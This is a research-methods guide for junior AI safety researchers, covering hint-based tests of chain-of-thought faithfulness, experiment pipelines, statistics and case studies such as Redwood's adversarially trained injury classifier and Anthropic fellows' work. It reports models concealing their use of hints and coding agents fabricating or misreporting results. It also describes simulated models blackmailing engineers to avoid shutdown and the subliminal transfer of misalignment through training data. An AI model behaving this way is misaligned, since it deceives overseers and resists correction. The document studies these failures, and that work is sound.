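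**Supervised fine-tuning** needs a dataset of good answers, a training service or rented processors, and suitable settings, above all the learning rate, batch size and number of passes through the data. In 2024 Perez suggested starting with OpenAI's fine-tuning service because its default settings were good. He also recommends checking that the model beats random guessing on examples it hasn't seen. Training reduces an error score called the loss. Random guessing gives a loss of −ln(0.5), or about 0.69, with two options, and about 1.39 with the four options in the hint experiment.

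Fine-tuning can show whether the model will mention hints without a special prompt, and whether it will also mention kinds of hint that were absent from the training data. One experienced commenter on Hughes and Perez's post advises training on at least 1,000 examples before giving up on fine-tuning. If a prompt already works, fine-tuning is unnecessary unless the research question is about the effects of training.

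In reinforcement learning, the model tries a task and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Perez calls this "generally a last resort" because the experiments take longer, use more compute and require more complicated code. He wants a best-of-N version first, since it shows what high-scoring outputs look like before any training.

Some existing evidence is discouraging for the hint project. Young recounts that Chen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning based on outcomes improved faithfulness modestly before the gains levelled off. When training made models exploit hints more often to gain reward, they still admitted it less than 2% of the time. A junior who began with reinforcement learning could easily have spent weeks on an approach with a poor record. A team that studies how models learn to exploit their rewards has to use reinforcement learning,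 but it can still test the scoring with best-of-N first.

### What 0 cases in 50 trials means

Suppose the junior collects 50 switched answers and every chain of thought mentions the professor. That wouldn't be enough evidence to tell the supervisor that this model doesn't hide hints.

If the true rate of hiding is p, the chance of seeing no case in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 5.8% for 50 trials. Because ln(0.05) is close to −3, this is roughly 3/n, or 6% for 50 trials. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this shortcut for more than 30 trials, to remind surgeons who reported no complications that the risk might not be zero. After 50 trials without a case, the junior can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 6%, because a higher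 rate would produce such a run less than 5% of the time.

A lower rate is still quite possible. If the model hid the hint in 2% of switched answers, the junior would have a 36% chance of seeing no case in 50. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 trials.

The calculation also depends on what counts as a trial. O'Reilly's *Case Summary* points out that the trials must be independent and have the same probability. Fifty replies to one question therefore reveal little about other questions. Only switched answers count, so if 50 hinted questions produce ten switches, n is ten and the exact limit rises to 26%. If the reader misses half the hidden hints, the limit for 50 switches doubles to about 12%. The result covers only one model, one hint and one way of asking.

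Whether the project should end therefore depends on the rate that matters to the supervisor. A supervisor who expected a model to hide half its hints can stop after 50 clean cases, but one worried about a rare but serious failure needs many more.

### How the first test goes wrong

Some juniors train a model before anyone has tried a decent prompt. The usual signs are a week without a result and no answer when the supervisor asks how the model performs without the extra training. Even a successful training run is hard to interpret without that comparison.

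Testing an easier question than the one in the brief is a harder mistake to notice, because the experiment still runs and produces a result. A junior might search each chain of thought for the word "professor". That takes one line of code, but a model can repeat the remark without relying on it, or refer to it in other words. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* uses a judge model instead of word matching for similar reasons. To catch the mistake, the junior can write the conclusion using only what the code counted, then compare it with the original question. If the conclusion is "The word appeared in 31 of 50 answers", the junior can see that the test didn't measure whether the reasoning was faithful.

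A good idea can also fail because of a weak prompt. Steinhardt notes that if an approach has three steps and each can be done in ten ways, there are 1,000 versions of it, so one failed attempt rules out 0.1% of them. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models the same ambiguity mathematically, since a failure may mean either a bad approach or a hard problem. If the junior's notes contain two prompts and no explanation of why they failed, it is too early to stop. Worked examples and 100 samples would be a fairer test. Steinhardt once spent months on different approaches before noticing that they all failed for the same reason, which he could have learned from his data within a couple of weeks.

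Another mistake is polishing code too soon. Good tools speed up all later work, but Steinhardt notes that what the tools need to do also changes with experience. Several days of tidying code without a new plot is a bad sign. Perez favours working fast and improving the code only when its poor quality noticeably slows the project.

### When to go back to the supervisor

The junior should go back to the supervisor as soon as a result comes in that would end the project, before declaring the idea dead, since the supervisor may know a better prompt. The junior should also go back if the first transcripts show that the question has two meanings, or if a one-day test enters its third day. Another good time is just before the first training run, because mistakes after that waste more time and compute.

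Perez asks junior collaborators for an update after each full day of work, covering what they did, what they plan to do and what is blocking them. He warns that he may take up to a week to answer a message, so anyone who is stuck should book a meeting. He says most people book too few, and one of his fellows agreed in a comment. The junior should bring results and a ranked list of next steps, because the supervisor has seen less of the data and can judge such a list more easily than write one. If the junior leaves out even one or two details of the setup, the supervisor may be unable to interpret a result and may not look again for another 12 hours.

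### What coding agents have changed

Perez published his order in February 2024. A year later, Hughes and Perez considered AI coding tools essential, but the agent they tried, Devin, could get stuck on something as small as the wrong version of Python. *Tips on leveraging AI for empirical research*, based mostly on work with Claude Opus 4.8, describes a routine in which the researcher explains an experiment to an agent, does something else while it runs on a rented processor, and comes back to a written report. This works if the scope is right, and reviewing the agent's work now takes the most time.

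A good brief has therefore become more useful. Anthropic's *Long-Running Claude for Scientific Research* (2026) recommends letting agents work alone for long periods when the work is well scoped and has clear success criteria. Juniors need work to be defined in the same way. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with its coding agent and found that people typically made most of the decisions about what to do, while the agent made most of the decisions about how to do it. It also found that people with more expertise in the subject got more work out of each instruction. These findings are only suggestive evidence about research, because the sessions covered many kinds of coding and Anthropic sells the agent.

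The advice about notebooks is more dated. Most agents write and run whole scripts, according to Goodfire's *You and Your Research Agent*. If a script hits a trivial error after taking several minutes to load a model, the agent has to start again, whereas a person using a notebook can fix and rerun one block. Goodfire's post is undated, and the tools may have improved since. For now, a junior might let the agent run scripts and use a notebook themselves to read transcripts and draw plots.

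Light review still makes sense for a first test, but someone has to check that the agent ran the experiment in the brief. BlueDot Impact's *Why you should vibe-code your AI safety research sprint project* tells newcomers with 30 hours for a project to let AI write all the code and to practise choosing experiments instead. To check the code, it suggests asking the same model to summarise it and answer questions until the newcomer feels confident. This check is weak because a model that misunderstood the experiment may also misdescribe it. *Tips on leveraging AI for empirical research* suggests a better check, asking for a single file that reproduces the main result, then reading it from top to bottom and running it. The junior should still read some of the raw answers.

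Perez's order of prompting before fine-tuning probably still makes sense, even though agents may write the fine-tuning code in minutes. A failed training run has more possible causes than a failed prompt, and somebody has to work out which one it was. But once the target is clear, agents can do much of the search for a method. In a 2026 experiment, Anthropic had agents work on ten alignment failures and scored each method by how much of the gap between the starting model and perfect performance it closed. On deception, the agents' best method beat ideas from experienced researchers.

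## Building, running and checking the main experiments

After a day of testing in a chat window, the junior knows that one model follows the professor's hint and sometimes doesn't mention it. A paper needs more models, more kinds of hint and enough questions to measure reliably how often this happens. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) used 498 questions, twelve models and five kinds of hint. Including one unhinted answer per question from each model for comparison, that is about 36,000 requests. From this point on, most of the junior's work is software engineering.

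### When to leave the notebook

In an extended project, as Hughes and Perez describe it, the code moves out of the notebook into scripts that run from top to bottom the same way every time. Git records every version of the code, so collaborators can see who changed what. They review each other's changes to the core code, in pull requests small enough to read properly, but approve their own plotting notebooks with little review. Each experiment gets a dated folder with its scripts and settings, and ideally a note of the exact code version, so that someone can repeat it months later when a reviewer asks.

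The junior also writes tests, short programs that check the main code against known answers. One test might pass the reply "It can't be A, so the answer is B" to the function that extracts the chosen letter and check that it returns B. A dozen awkward replies copied from real transcripts make a good first set of test cases.

Restructuring the notebook takes time, which the team wastes if the idea then fails. Let p be the chance that the idea survives and C the days that restructuring takes. Let q be the chance that the notebook hides a bug that restructuring would catch, and R the days of results that the bug would spoil. On average, restructuring early wastes (1 − p) × C days, and waiting loses p × q × R days.

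Before the first test, p might be 30%, C four days, q 20% and R two days. Switching then wastes 2.8 days on average, while waiting loses about an hour of an eight-hour day. Once the idea has passed its early tests, p might be 80%, and a bug could spoil ten days of runs. With C and q unchanged, switching now wastes 0.8 days and waiting loses 1.6, so the junior should switch. These numbers are guesses, but the gap in the first comparison is so large that better guesses are unlikely to reverse it. Even if a coding agent cut the restructuring to one day, switching early would still lose several times as much time as waiting.

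The formula leaves out the worst outcome of switching too late, which is a bug that nobody finds before publication. Hughes and Perez say that restructuring often exposes bugs, and that code review has found many in their own projects. Engineers may skip the notebook if a project needs a lot of infrastructure from the start.

### From a table of questions to a plot

The junior starts with a dataset, a table with one row per question. Each row holds an identifier, the question, the options, the correct letter and the letter the hint will suggest. Taking the first 300 rows is a common mistake, because many datasets are sorted and the first 300 questions may all be about law. An experienced commenter on Hughes and Perez's post advises always shuffling, and warns against Python's built-in hash function, which can give a different number for the same text each time a program starts. If the junior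 used it to choose the hinted letters, they could change from one run to the next.

Prompts come from a template with slots for the question and the hint. Both conditions should use the same template, so that the hint is the only difference between them. Each open-weight model also needs special markers around the user's message. Without them the model still replies, but its replies are worse, and the junior may blame the model. Printing and reading a few finished prompts catches most of these mistakes.

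Next, the code has to send the prompts. If each reply takes 20 seconds, sending 36,000 requests one after another would take more than eight days, but sending 100 at a time would take about two hours. Beginners often write a loop that looks concurrent but waits for each reply before sending the next prompt. The choice of method also matters at larger scales. One reader of Hughes and Perez's post ran requests in separate threads, which the operating system manages, until the program could not start any more. He switched to asyncio, a lighter method within Python that Hughes recommends for thousands of simultaneous requests.

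The code should store every response as it arrives. If the run crashes at request 30,000, the junior can then restart it without paying for the first 29,999 again. This is called caching. The code looks up a stored response by the prompt, the model and the settings. If the junior asks a question five times to see how often the answer varies, the lookup must also include the attempt number. Otherwise the program returns the first answer five times, and the model appears perfectly consistent.

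Grading is the hardest part to get right. A rule can extract the chosen letter, but deciding whether the chain of thought admits to using the hint takes judgement. Young searched each text for phrases that suggest an admission, such as a reference to an answer key, then had three language models vote on the texts where the search found none. On the same 10,276 switched answers, the faithfulness rate was 74.4% with the phrase search alone, 82.6% with the search and vote combined, and 69.7% with a separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4.

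The gap was widest for hints about someone's opinion, where the combined method gave 97.3% and Sonnet 53.9%. In a typical case, the model writes that the professor suggested B, works through the chemistry and also arrives at B. The phrase search counts this as an admission, but Sonnet does not, because the model seems to have reached B by its own reasoning. Young considers both readings defensible, but the choice changes which model ranks first. Qwen3.5-27B came first of twelve under the combined method and seventh under Sonnet. A junior should therefore publish the judge's full prompt and, if possible, report results from two graders. Sonnet's verdicts on all 10,276 texts cost $48.99, so a second grader is usually affordable.

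For the analysis, Hughes and Perez recommend a single file in which each line holds one response, its prompt and all the settings. The junior engineer loads the file into a table and computes the rates. If the code drops replies without a recognisable answer letter, and a hint makes such replies more common, the rates with and without the hint no longer cover the same questions. Counting the rows before and after each step takes a minute and shows whether any were dropped.

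A separate script should make the plot from the saved results, so that changing a label doesn't require rerunning the experiment. Common mistakes are plotting an out-of-date results file and swapping two labels. A badly chosen axis can also hide a result. In *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, Perez describes a project on jailbreaking by repeated sampling. His team saw a clean trend only after plotting the negative logarithm of the success rate, with both axes on logarithmic scales.

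### Inspect as a starting point

A junior can use *Inspect*, a free framework from the UK AI Security Institute, instead of writing all of this from scratch. It divides an experiment into datasets, solvers and scorers. A dataset lists inputs with their correct answers or grading guidance. Solvers turn each input into a final output, and the simplest solver just calls the model once. Scorers grade that output by comparing text or using another model as the grader. Inspect also handles concurrent requests and caching, and includes a viewer for individual transcripts. You can change the model with one command-line setting.

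For the hint experiment, the junior would supply the questions, a short solver that inserts the hint, and a scorer that compares the answers and checks the reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute also provides more than 200 ready-made evaluations. According to *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals*, a set of notes on a talk about the framework, the institute uses Inspect for nearly all its automated evaluations, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also adopted it, so learning it may help a junior in a later job.

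Hughes and Perez think Inspect can speed up work considerably for someone who has taken the time to learn it. The experienced commenter on their post prefers as few unfamiliar libraries as possible, because bugs are harder to find in code you don't understand. Either approach can work for an experiment this simple. Inspect reduces the amount of routine code to write, but the junior still has to write the grading instructions, and most of the errors described in the rest of this section could happen just as easily in Inspect.

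### The overnight cycle

Perez wants some experiment running almost all the time. Runs that the team repeats often should take no longer than about 16 hours, so the junior can start one in the evening, read the results in the morning and spend the day preparing the next.

Suppose the junior starts runs at six in the evening, Monday to Friday, and needs a working day between reading one result and starting the next run. A 16-hour run ends at ten the next morning, so the junior gets five results a week, reading the result of Friday's run on Monday. With 40-hour runs, the junior gets three results a week, because Monday's run ends on Wednesday morning, Wednesday's ends on Friday morning, and Friday's runs over the weekend. Over a ten-week fellowship, the junior gets 50 results from 16-hour runs or 30 from 40-hour runs.

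A week has enough hours for ten 16-hour runs or four 40-hour runs, but the actual numbers are lower because nobody is there to start new runs at night or on weekends. The same schedule shows why 16 hours is a sensible limit. A 24-hour run ends at the close of the working day, so the junior loses a whole day and gets three results a week, the same as with 40-hour runs. Cutting the run to 16 hours raises that to five.

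A team with enough compute can run independent experiments side by side, so it may get many more results from either schedule. Run length limits progress when each experiment depends on the last, as it usually does while a team is still working out why something happens. Twelve dependent experiments take about two and a half weeks with 16-hour runs and four weeks with 40-hour runs. Final runs for a paper can take longer because the team does them only once. Young, for example, collected model responses over two weeks.

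Perez suggests shortening runs by using a smaller model, fewer test items, shorter prompts or shorter replies. He also checks that the model stops where it should, because the team pays for any extra text and then throws it away. Hughes and Perez send overnight jobs through OpenAI's and Anthropic's batch services, which are cheaper and handle more requests but may take hours to reply.

Before leaving an experiment to run overnight, the junior should send five questions through the whole pipeline, including the plotting script, to catch errors such as typos while there is still time to fix them. The commenter on Hughes and Perez's post also suggests estimating the cost and speed of a run beforehand and comparing the estimate with the first few minutes. A run that is ten times slower than expected may be waiting for replies one at a time or using the wrong processor.

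### How many items are enough

A test on 300 questions gives only an estimate of the rate on all similar questions. If the true rate is p and the team tests n independent items, about 95% of estimates fall within this margin of the truth:

margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

The margin of error is widest when the measured rate is near 50%, where it is ±5.7 percentage points with 300 items and ±3.1 with 1,000. At a rate near 10%, the margins shrink to ±3.4 and ±1.9 points. Halving the margin at a given rate takes four times as many items.

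Perez regards 300 items as the minimum for a clean signal and 1,000 as "pretty safe". The lower figure comes from a project on how performance changes with model size, where 300 items were enough to show clear trends. For faithfulness, only answers that switched to the hinted letter count toward these totals. About a third of answers did so in Young's data, and at that rate a team needs nearly 900 hinted questions to get 300 switched answers.

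Comparing two conditions is harder because both estimates are uncertain. With separate questions in each condition, the margins combine to give one about 1.4 times as wide:

| Items per condition | One rate near 50% | Difference between two conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points | ±13.9 points |
| 300 | ±5.7 points | ±8.0 points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | ±4.4 points |
| 4,000 | ±1.5 points | ±2.2 points |

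A rise from 48% to 53% on 300 items is therefore very weak evidence that a new prompt raises the rate. The table also makes small tests look more sensitive than they are. If the true difference is exactly eight points, a comparison with 300 items per condition detects it only about half the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the team needs about 3.9/d² items per condition, where d is the true difference as a fraction. That is roughly 390 items for a ten-point difference and 1,570 for a five-point difference.

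Juniors sometimes decide whether two conditions differ by checking whether their error bars overlap. This test is too strict. With 300 items per condition, the error bars for rates of 45.5% and 54.5% overlap, even though the nine-point difference exceeds its eight-point margin of error.

Asking the same questions in both conditions usually makes the comparison more precise, since hard questions are then hard in both. The measured difference depends only on the questions whose answers change between correct and wrong. Suppose 300 questions are asked under two prompts, and 45 answers become correct under the new prompt while 21 become wrong. Accuracy rises by eight percentage points, and the 95% margin of error for paired data is 1.96 × √(45 + 21 − (45 − 21)²/300) / 300, or ±5.2 points. With a separate set of questions for each prompt, the same gain would have been of borderline statistical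 significance.

These margins don't cover mistakes in measurement. The sampling margin for each of Young's graders was less than one point, far smaller than the gaps between the graders, and collecting more answers would not have closed those gaps.

### Errors that don't crash the program

Most of the mistakes described above let the program finish and produce a plausible plot. They are harder to notice than a crash, so the junior has to look for them.

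The junior should start by reading raw outputs. If a fault affects one response in ten, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one example. If it affects one in 20, the chance is still 79%. The sample must be random because the first 30 responses in the file may all come from the same subject. It should also include responses from each condition, because a fault that affects both equally does less harm to a comparison than one that affects them unequally.

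The junior can also run the code on a case with a known answer. When fine-tuning a two-option classifier, for example, the loss should start near 0.693, which is the loss from guessing. If it is still there after an hour of training, the labels may no longer match the questions. If it falls almost to zero within minutes, the answer has probably leaked into the prompt. Perez looks at both loss and accuracy, because accuracy alone can mislead. A model that is right 60% of the time but always 99% confident is more accurate than guessing, but its loss is about 1.85, far worse than 0.693.

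The questions without a hint serve as one control. A second control replaces the hint with an irrelevant remark of the same length, such as "The professor enjoys sailing." If answers switch to the target letter just as often after that remark, something other than the professor's opinion is causing the switches.

To check the automatic grader, a person labels 50 to 100 responses without seeing its verdicts. Simple percentage agreement can flatter a grader when nearly all the answers are the same, so researchers often use Cohen's kappa:

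κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Young's results for opinion hints show why it matters to correct for chance agreement. The combined method and Sonnet gave the same verdict on 56.5% of the 2,034 texts. But the combined method called 97.2% of the texts faithful and Sonnet called 53.9% faithful, so they would have agreed on 53.7% by chance. That gives a kappa of 0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement. In 883 of the 885 disagreements, the combined method called the text faithful and Sonnet did not. Young had no human labels to show which grader was closer to a person's judgement.

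Finally, someone other than the junior should rerun the experiment from a fresh copy of the code, on a machine that has none of the junior's files. This exposes results that depend on an unsaved notebook cell or an old cached response. The rerun has to ignore the cache for at least a sample of questions, or it will load the old answers. The new numbers may still differ a little, because commercial models can give different replies to the same prompt even at their least random setting.

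### A false result and the check that exposed it

Suppose a team wants to know whether a model is less likely to disclose that it used a hint when it reasons for longer. The junior collects 300 switched answers with a short limit on reasoning and 300 with a long one. The judge finds that the model discloses using the hint in 80% of the short texts but only 52% of the long ones, a difference of 28 points with a margin of error of about seven. An attractive explanation is that longer reasoning gives the model more room to invent other reasons.

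To save money, though, the junior had sent the judge only the first 4,000 characters of each text. This is an easy shortcut, and Young also cut texts to 4,000 characters before passing them to the three voting models. In this example the model tends to mention the professor near the end, just before it settles on an answer, so the cut removes that mention from many of the long texts but leaves the short ones whole.

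Before showing the plot to the supervisor, the junior picks 50 texts at random from each condition and reads them in full, with the judge's verdicts hidden. The junior and the judge agree on 48 of the 50 short texts. The junior finds an admission in 40 of the long texts, while the judge finds one in only 26 of those 40 and in none of the other 10. If the 14 disagreements were random slips, the chance of all of them going the same way would be about one in 8,000. The junior goes back to those 14 texts and finds that every admission comes after the 4,000th character.

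Because the code stored every response, the junior only has to repeat the grading. At Young's price for Sonnet, 600 verdicts cost about $3. With the full texts, the judge finds admissions in about 80% of the responses in each group, so the difference between the groups disappears.

The junior found this error by reading the model's full outputs instead of the shortened texts that the pipeline passed to the judge. Several other checks would have missed it. A clean rerun would have cut the texts again and reproduced the 28 points. More data would have narrowed the error bars around the wrong number, and a second judge reading the same shortened texts would have given similar scores.

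### How often research code is wrong

Nobody seems to have counted how often coding errors change the conclusions of AI safety papers. The best recent evidence on code written by people comes from social science. In *Reproducibility and Robustness of Economics and Political Science Research* (Brodeur, 2026), teams re-examined 110 articles from leading journals that all require authors to share data and code. The teams could reproduce the published results about 85% of the time but found coding errors in about a quarter of the studies, so reproducing a paper's results doesn't show that its code is correct.

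Not all of these errors affected the conclusions, and Brodeur gives no percentage for those that did. The serious ones included many duplicated observations and a mislabeled main treatment variable. In 23 cases a team also rewrote the analysis in different statistical software, which produced major differences in three studies and minor ones in ten. Three out of 23 is 13%, but with so few cases the true share could be from about 3% to 34%. Teams chose most of the articles themselves, and many authors had not shared the code that cleaned their raw data, so the project probably missed some errors.

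Machine learning has no equivalent count. *To Err Is Human* (Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes in 2,500 papers from two leading conferences and a journal. GPT-5 flagged at least one potentially substantive mistake in 24% to 36% of papers, depending on the venue. One paper, for example, gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs when it had about 0.3 million. Human reviewers confirmed 83% of the flagged mistakes they checked, but GPT-5 caught only 60% of the mistakes the researchers planted. It read the papers but not the code, and over half of the mistakes it found were in the mathematics. Mistakes likely to confuse a typical reader also counted as substantive, even if they didn't change a conclusion.

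Errors in the code are harder to see from outside. *Position* (2026) notes that a mistake can invalidate an experiment without leaving a trace in the paper. One guide from *ReproBridge* (2026), a project that helps people reproduce machine learning papers, describes a learning rate ten times higher in the released code than in the paper. A separate AI-assisted ReproBridge analysis recorded 238 contradictions between papers and code. No person validated these findings, so they are more useful for deciding what to check than for estimating an error rate. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, cites a 2025 attempt to replicate 18 studies centred on language models. It fully reproduced none of the studies that had runnable code. That sounds worse than the record in social science, but failing to get the same numbers doesn't prove that the original results were wrong, especially when companies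 keep changing the models the studies used.

AI agents more often make a different mistake, reporting numbers that their own experiments did not produce. For *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), Zhang, Wang and colleagues had three coding agents write 39 papers each and compared the papers with the saved results. The numbers did not match in 5% of papers by Codex with GPT-5.4, 31% by Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and 77% by Kimi Code with K2.5. Even so, an automated reviewer that saw only the text scored Claude Code's papers about the same as an average human submission to a leading conference. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites a 2025 benchmark whose creators found made-up or invalid results in about 80% of the cases they inspected.

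Newer models may make fewer errors of this kind, and the three agents varied too widely for an average to mean much. But working code doesn't guarantee sound conclusions. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without human help. However, they tested their hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented the negative results as real findings, although they had spent less than half of their budget for model calls. When automated reviewers criticised the design, the agents mostly added caveats and carried on.

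*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) lists related failures, such as treating a bug as a discovery, or noticing a failed check and leaving it out of the conclusions. A junior who supervises agents therefore has to both ask for checks and read their results. Zhang and colleagues' comparison is easy to copy. The junior looks in the saved results for the line that each number in the draft came from, and deletes any number that doesn't have one.

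## What juniors did on published projects

Papers list who worked on a project, but often don't make clear who thought of the experiments and who ran them. Redwood Research's first project is fairly easy to follow. Someone outside the team proposed it, one of Redwood's leaders described the work about seven weeks in, and the team criticised its own results four months after the paper came out. It is harder to separate the fellows' ideas from their mentors' in three projects from Anthropic's fellowship, on subliminal learning, agentic misalignment and model spec midtraining.

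### Redwood's story filter

Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, suggested the project to Redwood, which started work in August 2021. The aim was to make a model avoid one kind of output so reliably that nobody could find a failure, because a powerful future system might need to avoid deceiving its creators just as reliably. As a harmless stand-in for that task, Redwood had a model continue stories without injuring any characters.

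*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) describes a system built from two models. The first, fine-tuned on fan fiction, read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth. The second, a classifier, scored how likely the new sentence was to introduce an injury. If the score was too high, the system discarded the sentence and the first model tried again. Redwood had also planned to train a single model that would write safe sentences without the classifier, but the published system kept it.

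The team improved the classifier by adversarial training, which means finding inputs that a model gets wrong and training it on them. After training a first version on 166,210 labelled excerpts, the team paid contractors to write passages describing injuries that the classifier missed. GPT-3 then paraphrased these passages to produce more. In a third round, the contractors used a tool that highlighted the words with the most influence on the classifier's score and suggested replacements that would lower it. Contractors using the tool needed 26 minutes on average to find a new failure in the final classifier, up from 13 for the first version. Without the tool, the average rose from 20 minutes to 44.

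Adversarial training made no visible difference on ordinary stories. The team tested 100,033 random excerpts, of which 2,447 contained an injury. The first and last classifiers each missed two of these. With only two failures, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.01% to 0.3%, so the test was too small to show whether the training had halved the rate or had no effect.

### What the engineers worked on

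*Redwood Research's current project* (Shlegeris, 2021), an early account of the project, lists six full-time technical staff, including Shlegeris, and five other technical contributors. Redwood was hiring, and Shlegeris gave examples of what he expected new engineers to do. An infrastructure engineer might build a web page where contractors compare two sentences, or write code to split training across several processors. A machine learning engineer might limit the size of each training update and test whether this helped, or find out how other researchers train classifiers when one label is rare.

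One sample task was closer to research. A team wants to study a system that writes sentences one at a time and stops at the first safe one, but to save time, the code writes ten at once and keeps the safest. The new engineer would have to work out whether this shortcut made the results misleading.

Larger questions were also open. One test story ended with priests aiming deadly spells at a character, followed by "A few did. And they were successful." Small language models didn't seem to understand that this was bad for the character. Shlegeris decided not to count such cases as failures because he cared most about harm that a model understands, but he was unsure whether this was right. He was also unsure which stories to test on. Fewer than 1% of random excerpts were at all likely to continue with an injury, so even a poor filter would do well on most of them.

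Christiano's suggestion therefore left the team a lot to decide. Shlegeris's account shows that the people carrying out the project helped define it, but he was one of Redwood's leaders, so it doesn't show how much the junior members helped define it.

To save effort, the team fine-tuned the story model on the first files in alphabetical order, and almost all of them were about Alex Rider, a fictional teenage spy. When a character in a test story had to give his name, the model answered "Alex" about 70% of the time. Shuffling the files would have prevented this, but the team hadn't got around to retraining the model when Shlegeris wrote about it.

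### How the team judged the result

In September 2022, the team wrote that it had fallen well short of its goal. The system still produced descriptions of injuries on randomly chosen stories, and the extra training had not eliminated the worst failures. After the paper came out, one member of the team spent about 40 minutes with the rewriting tool and found a sentence in which a man's eyes explode and he dies instantly. The classifier gave the sentence a 0.10% chance of containing an injury, below the filter's 0.18% rejection threshold.

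The team regretted the positive tone of its first blog post about the results. It considered the project useful practice but thought it had contributed much less to alignment than hoped. The team did not claim to have shown that the method can't work, since its own training choices might explain the failure.

Some of those choices were about execution. The team had updated the classifier only once while contractors were using the final tool, and many contractors found a simple trick and repeated it. More frequent updates would have stopped those tricks from working and forced contractors to look for others. The instructions also encouraged borderline cases, because contractors had to push the score as low as possible while keeping an injury in the text. They often described injuries vaguely as a result, so the training data contained few blatant ones. The classifier was also small and had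 hardly learned from the examples contractors made with the tool. With the cut-off at 50%, it labelled more than 99% of a held-out set of these examples harmless, although most contained an injury.

Another problem was the task. A classifier can miss an injury because it doesn't understand the story. A larger model would understand more stories and miss fewer injuries, but this would reveal little about how to stop a capable model from doing something harmful on purpose. The team concluded that it should have chosen a task in which only a capable model could cause a catastrophe. It then moved to simpler tasks that a computer could check, which let it run experiments much faster.

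### The criticism and the replies

In early 2023, a group of outside critics called Redwood's failure "wholly unsurprising". Researchers had spent almost a decade trying to protect image classifiers from deliberately misleading inputs, with little success even when attackers could change each image only slightly. Redwood had allowed attackers to write anything. The critics thought Redwood could have saved considerable time and money by reading more of this research and consulting specialists.

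They also thought that Redwood lacked senior machine learning researchers. Its most experienced machine learning researcher had spent four years at OpenAI, which the critics compared to having just finished a PhD. Shlegeris, the chief technology officer, had three years of software engineering experience and a limited background in machine learning research. Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt had much more experience but only advised part-time.

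Steinhardt replied that almost any ambitious project looks obviously doomed once it has failed. People had advised him against some of his own most successful projects for similar reasons. He defended the goal of resisting unrestricted attacks, but agreed that Redwood had made the project too hard by also relying on human judgements of what counts as an injury. He said that Redwood cared mainly about unrestricted attacks, had added the reliance on human judgements somewhat arbitrarily, and should have started with the simplest case.

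Steinhardt rated Shlegeris above most people with machine learning PhDs, mainly for his conceptual ability, but considered him weaker than them at empirical machine learning and thought he would do best working with someone strong in it. This assessment partly supports the critics' point about experience, although some of them raised their opinion of Shlegeris after reading it. Another commenter pointed out that senior researchers were so scarce that telling Redwood to hire some was not very useful advice.

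Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, accepted a different correction to the critics' argument, from a machine learning researcher who said that work on misleading text was a better comparison than work on images. Thomas recalled two main examples of such work from the time of the project, both involving Meta. He had fooled one of Meta's text classifiers by hand in about ten minutes, but needed Redwood's tools to fool Redwood's own classifier. This is some evidence of progress, though it comes from one person's informal attempts on two models trained for different tasks. Thomas also shared many of the critics' wider concerns, and blamed Redwood's low research output largely on its organisation and management.

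The critics later explained that they had mainly objected to the team's approach, rather than its choice of problem. They thought the team had needed a new approach, which more reading might have supplied. They and Steinhardt therefore disagreed more about how far reading could have improved the answer than about the question. The critics also admitted that more reading might have persuaded the team to drop an idea that it would have learned more from trying.

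### Three projects by Anthropic fellows

Anthropic's mentors pitch ideas, and fellows choose one and shape it "in close collaboration" with them. The original question therefore usually comes from a mentor, though any particular project may have started differently.

The first project tested whether a model can pass on a preference through data that never mentions it. The researchers told a "teacher" model to love owls, then had it continue lists of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". A "student" model trained only on those numbers sometimes developed a preference for owls too. The researchers published this in July 2025 as "subliminal learning". They also found that training on harmless-looking reasoning from a misaligned model can make the student misaligned, even after rigorous filtering of the data. According to Anthropic, the effect occurs only if the teacher and student have the same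 base model.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) recounts that the original paper, by Cloud and colleagues, reported subliminal learning reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models. The original paper also reported it in a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and another team later found it in a version of Google's Gemma 3. The 2026 paper concentrates on open-weight models because OpenAI doesn't reveal how its fine-tuning service works. It argues that the effect comes from LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest unchanged. If this is right, the student model still picks up the preference when trained with LoRA, but teams could perhaps avoid the problem by training differently.

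Anthropic attributes the research to fellows, so they presumably built and ran most of the experiments. In its account, Anthropic does not say who thought of using numbers or who wrote the paper. A mentor might have proposed the whole experiment, or only the general question of what models learn from one another's outputs.

In the second project, fellows studied what AI agents do when a company plans to replace them or gives them a goal that conflicts with their own. They tested 16 frontier models from several developers in simulated companies, where the models could send emails and read sensitive information without supervision. Models from different developers resorted to harmful behaviour, including blackmail. For example, a model might threaten an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers called this "agentic misalignment".

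A later paper, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), reports that Claude 4 was the first model family that Anthropic assessed for alignment problems during training, and that agentic misalignment was one of several problems this assessment found. The research question may therefore have come from Anthropic's staff, who noticed the behaviour first and asked the fellows to study it more widely. The fellows' early results may instead have led staff to look for it, as the paper doesn't report which came first. Testing 16 models in the same situations takes a lot of engineering, and the fellows probably did most of that work. It is also unclear who drafted the report.

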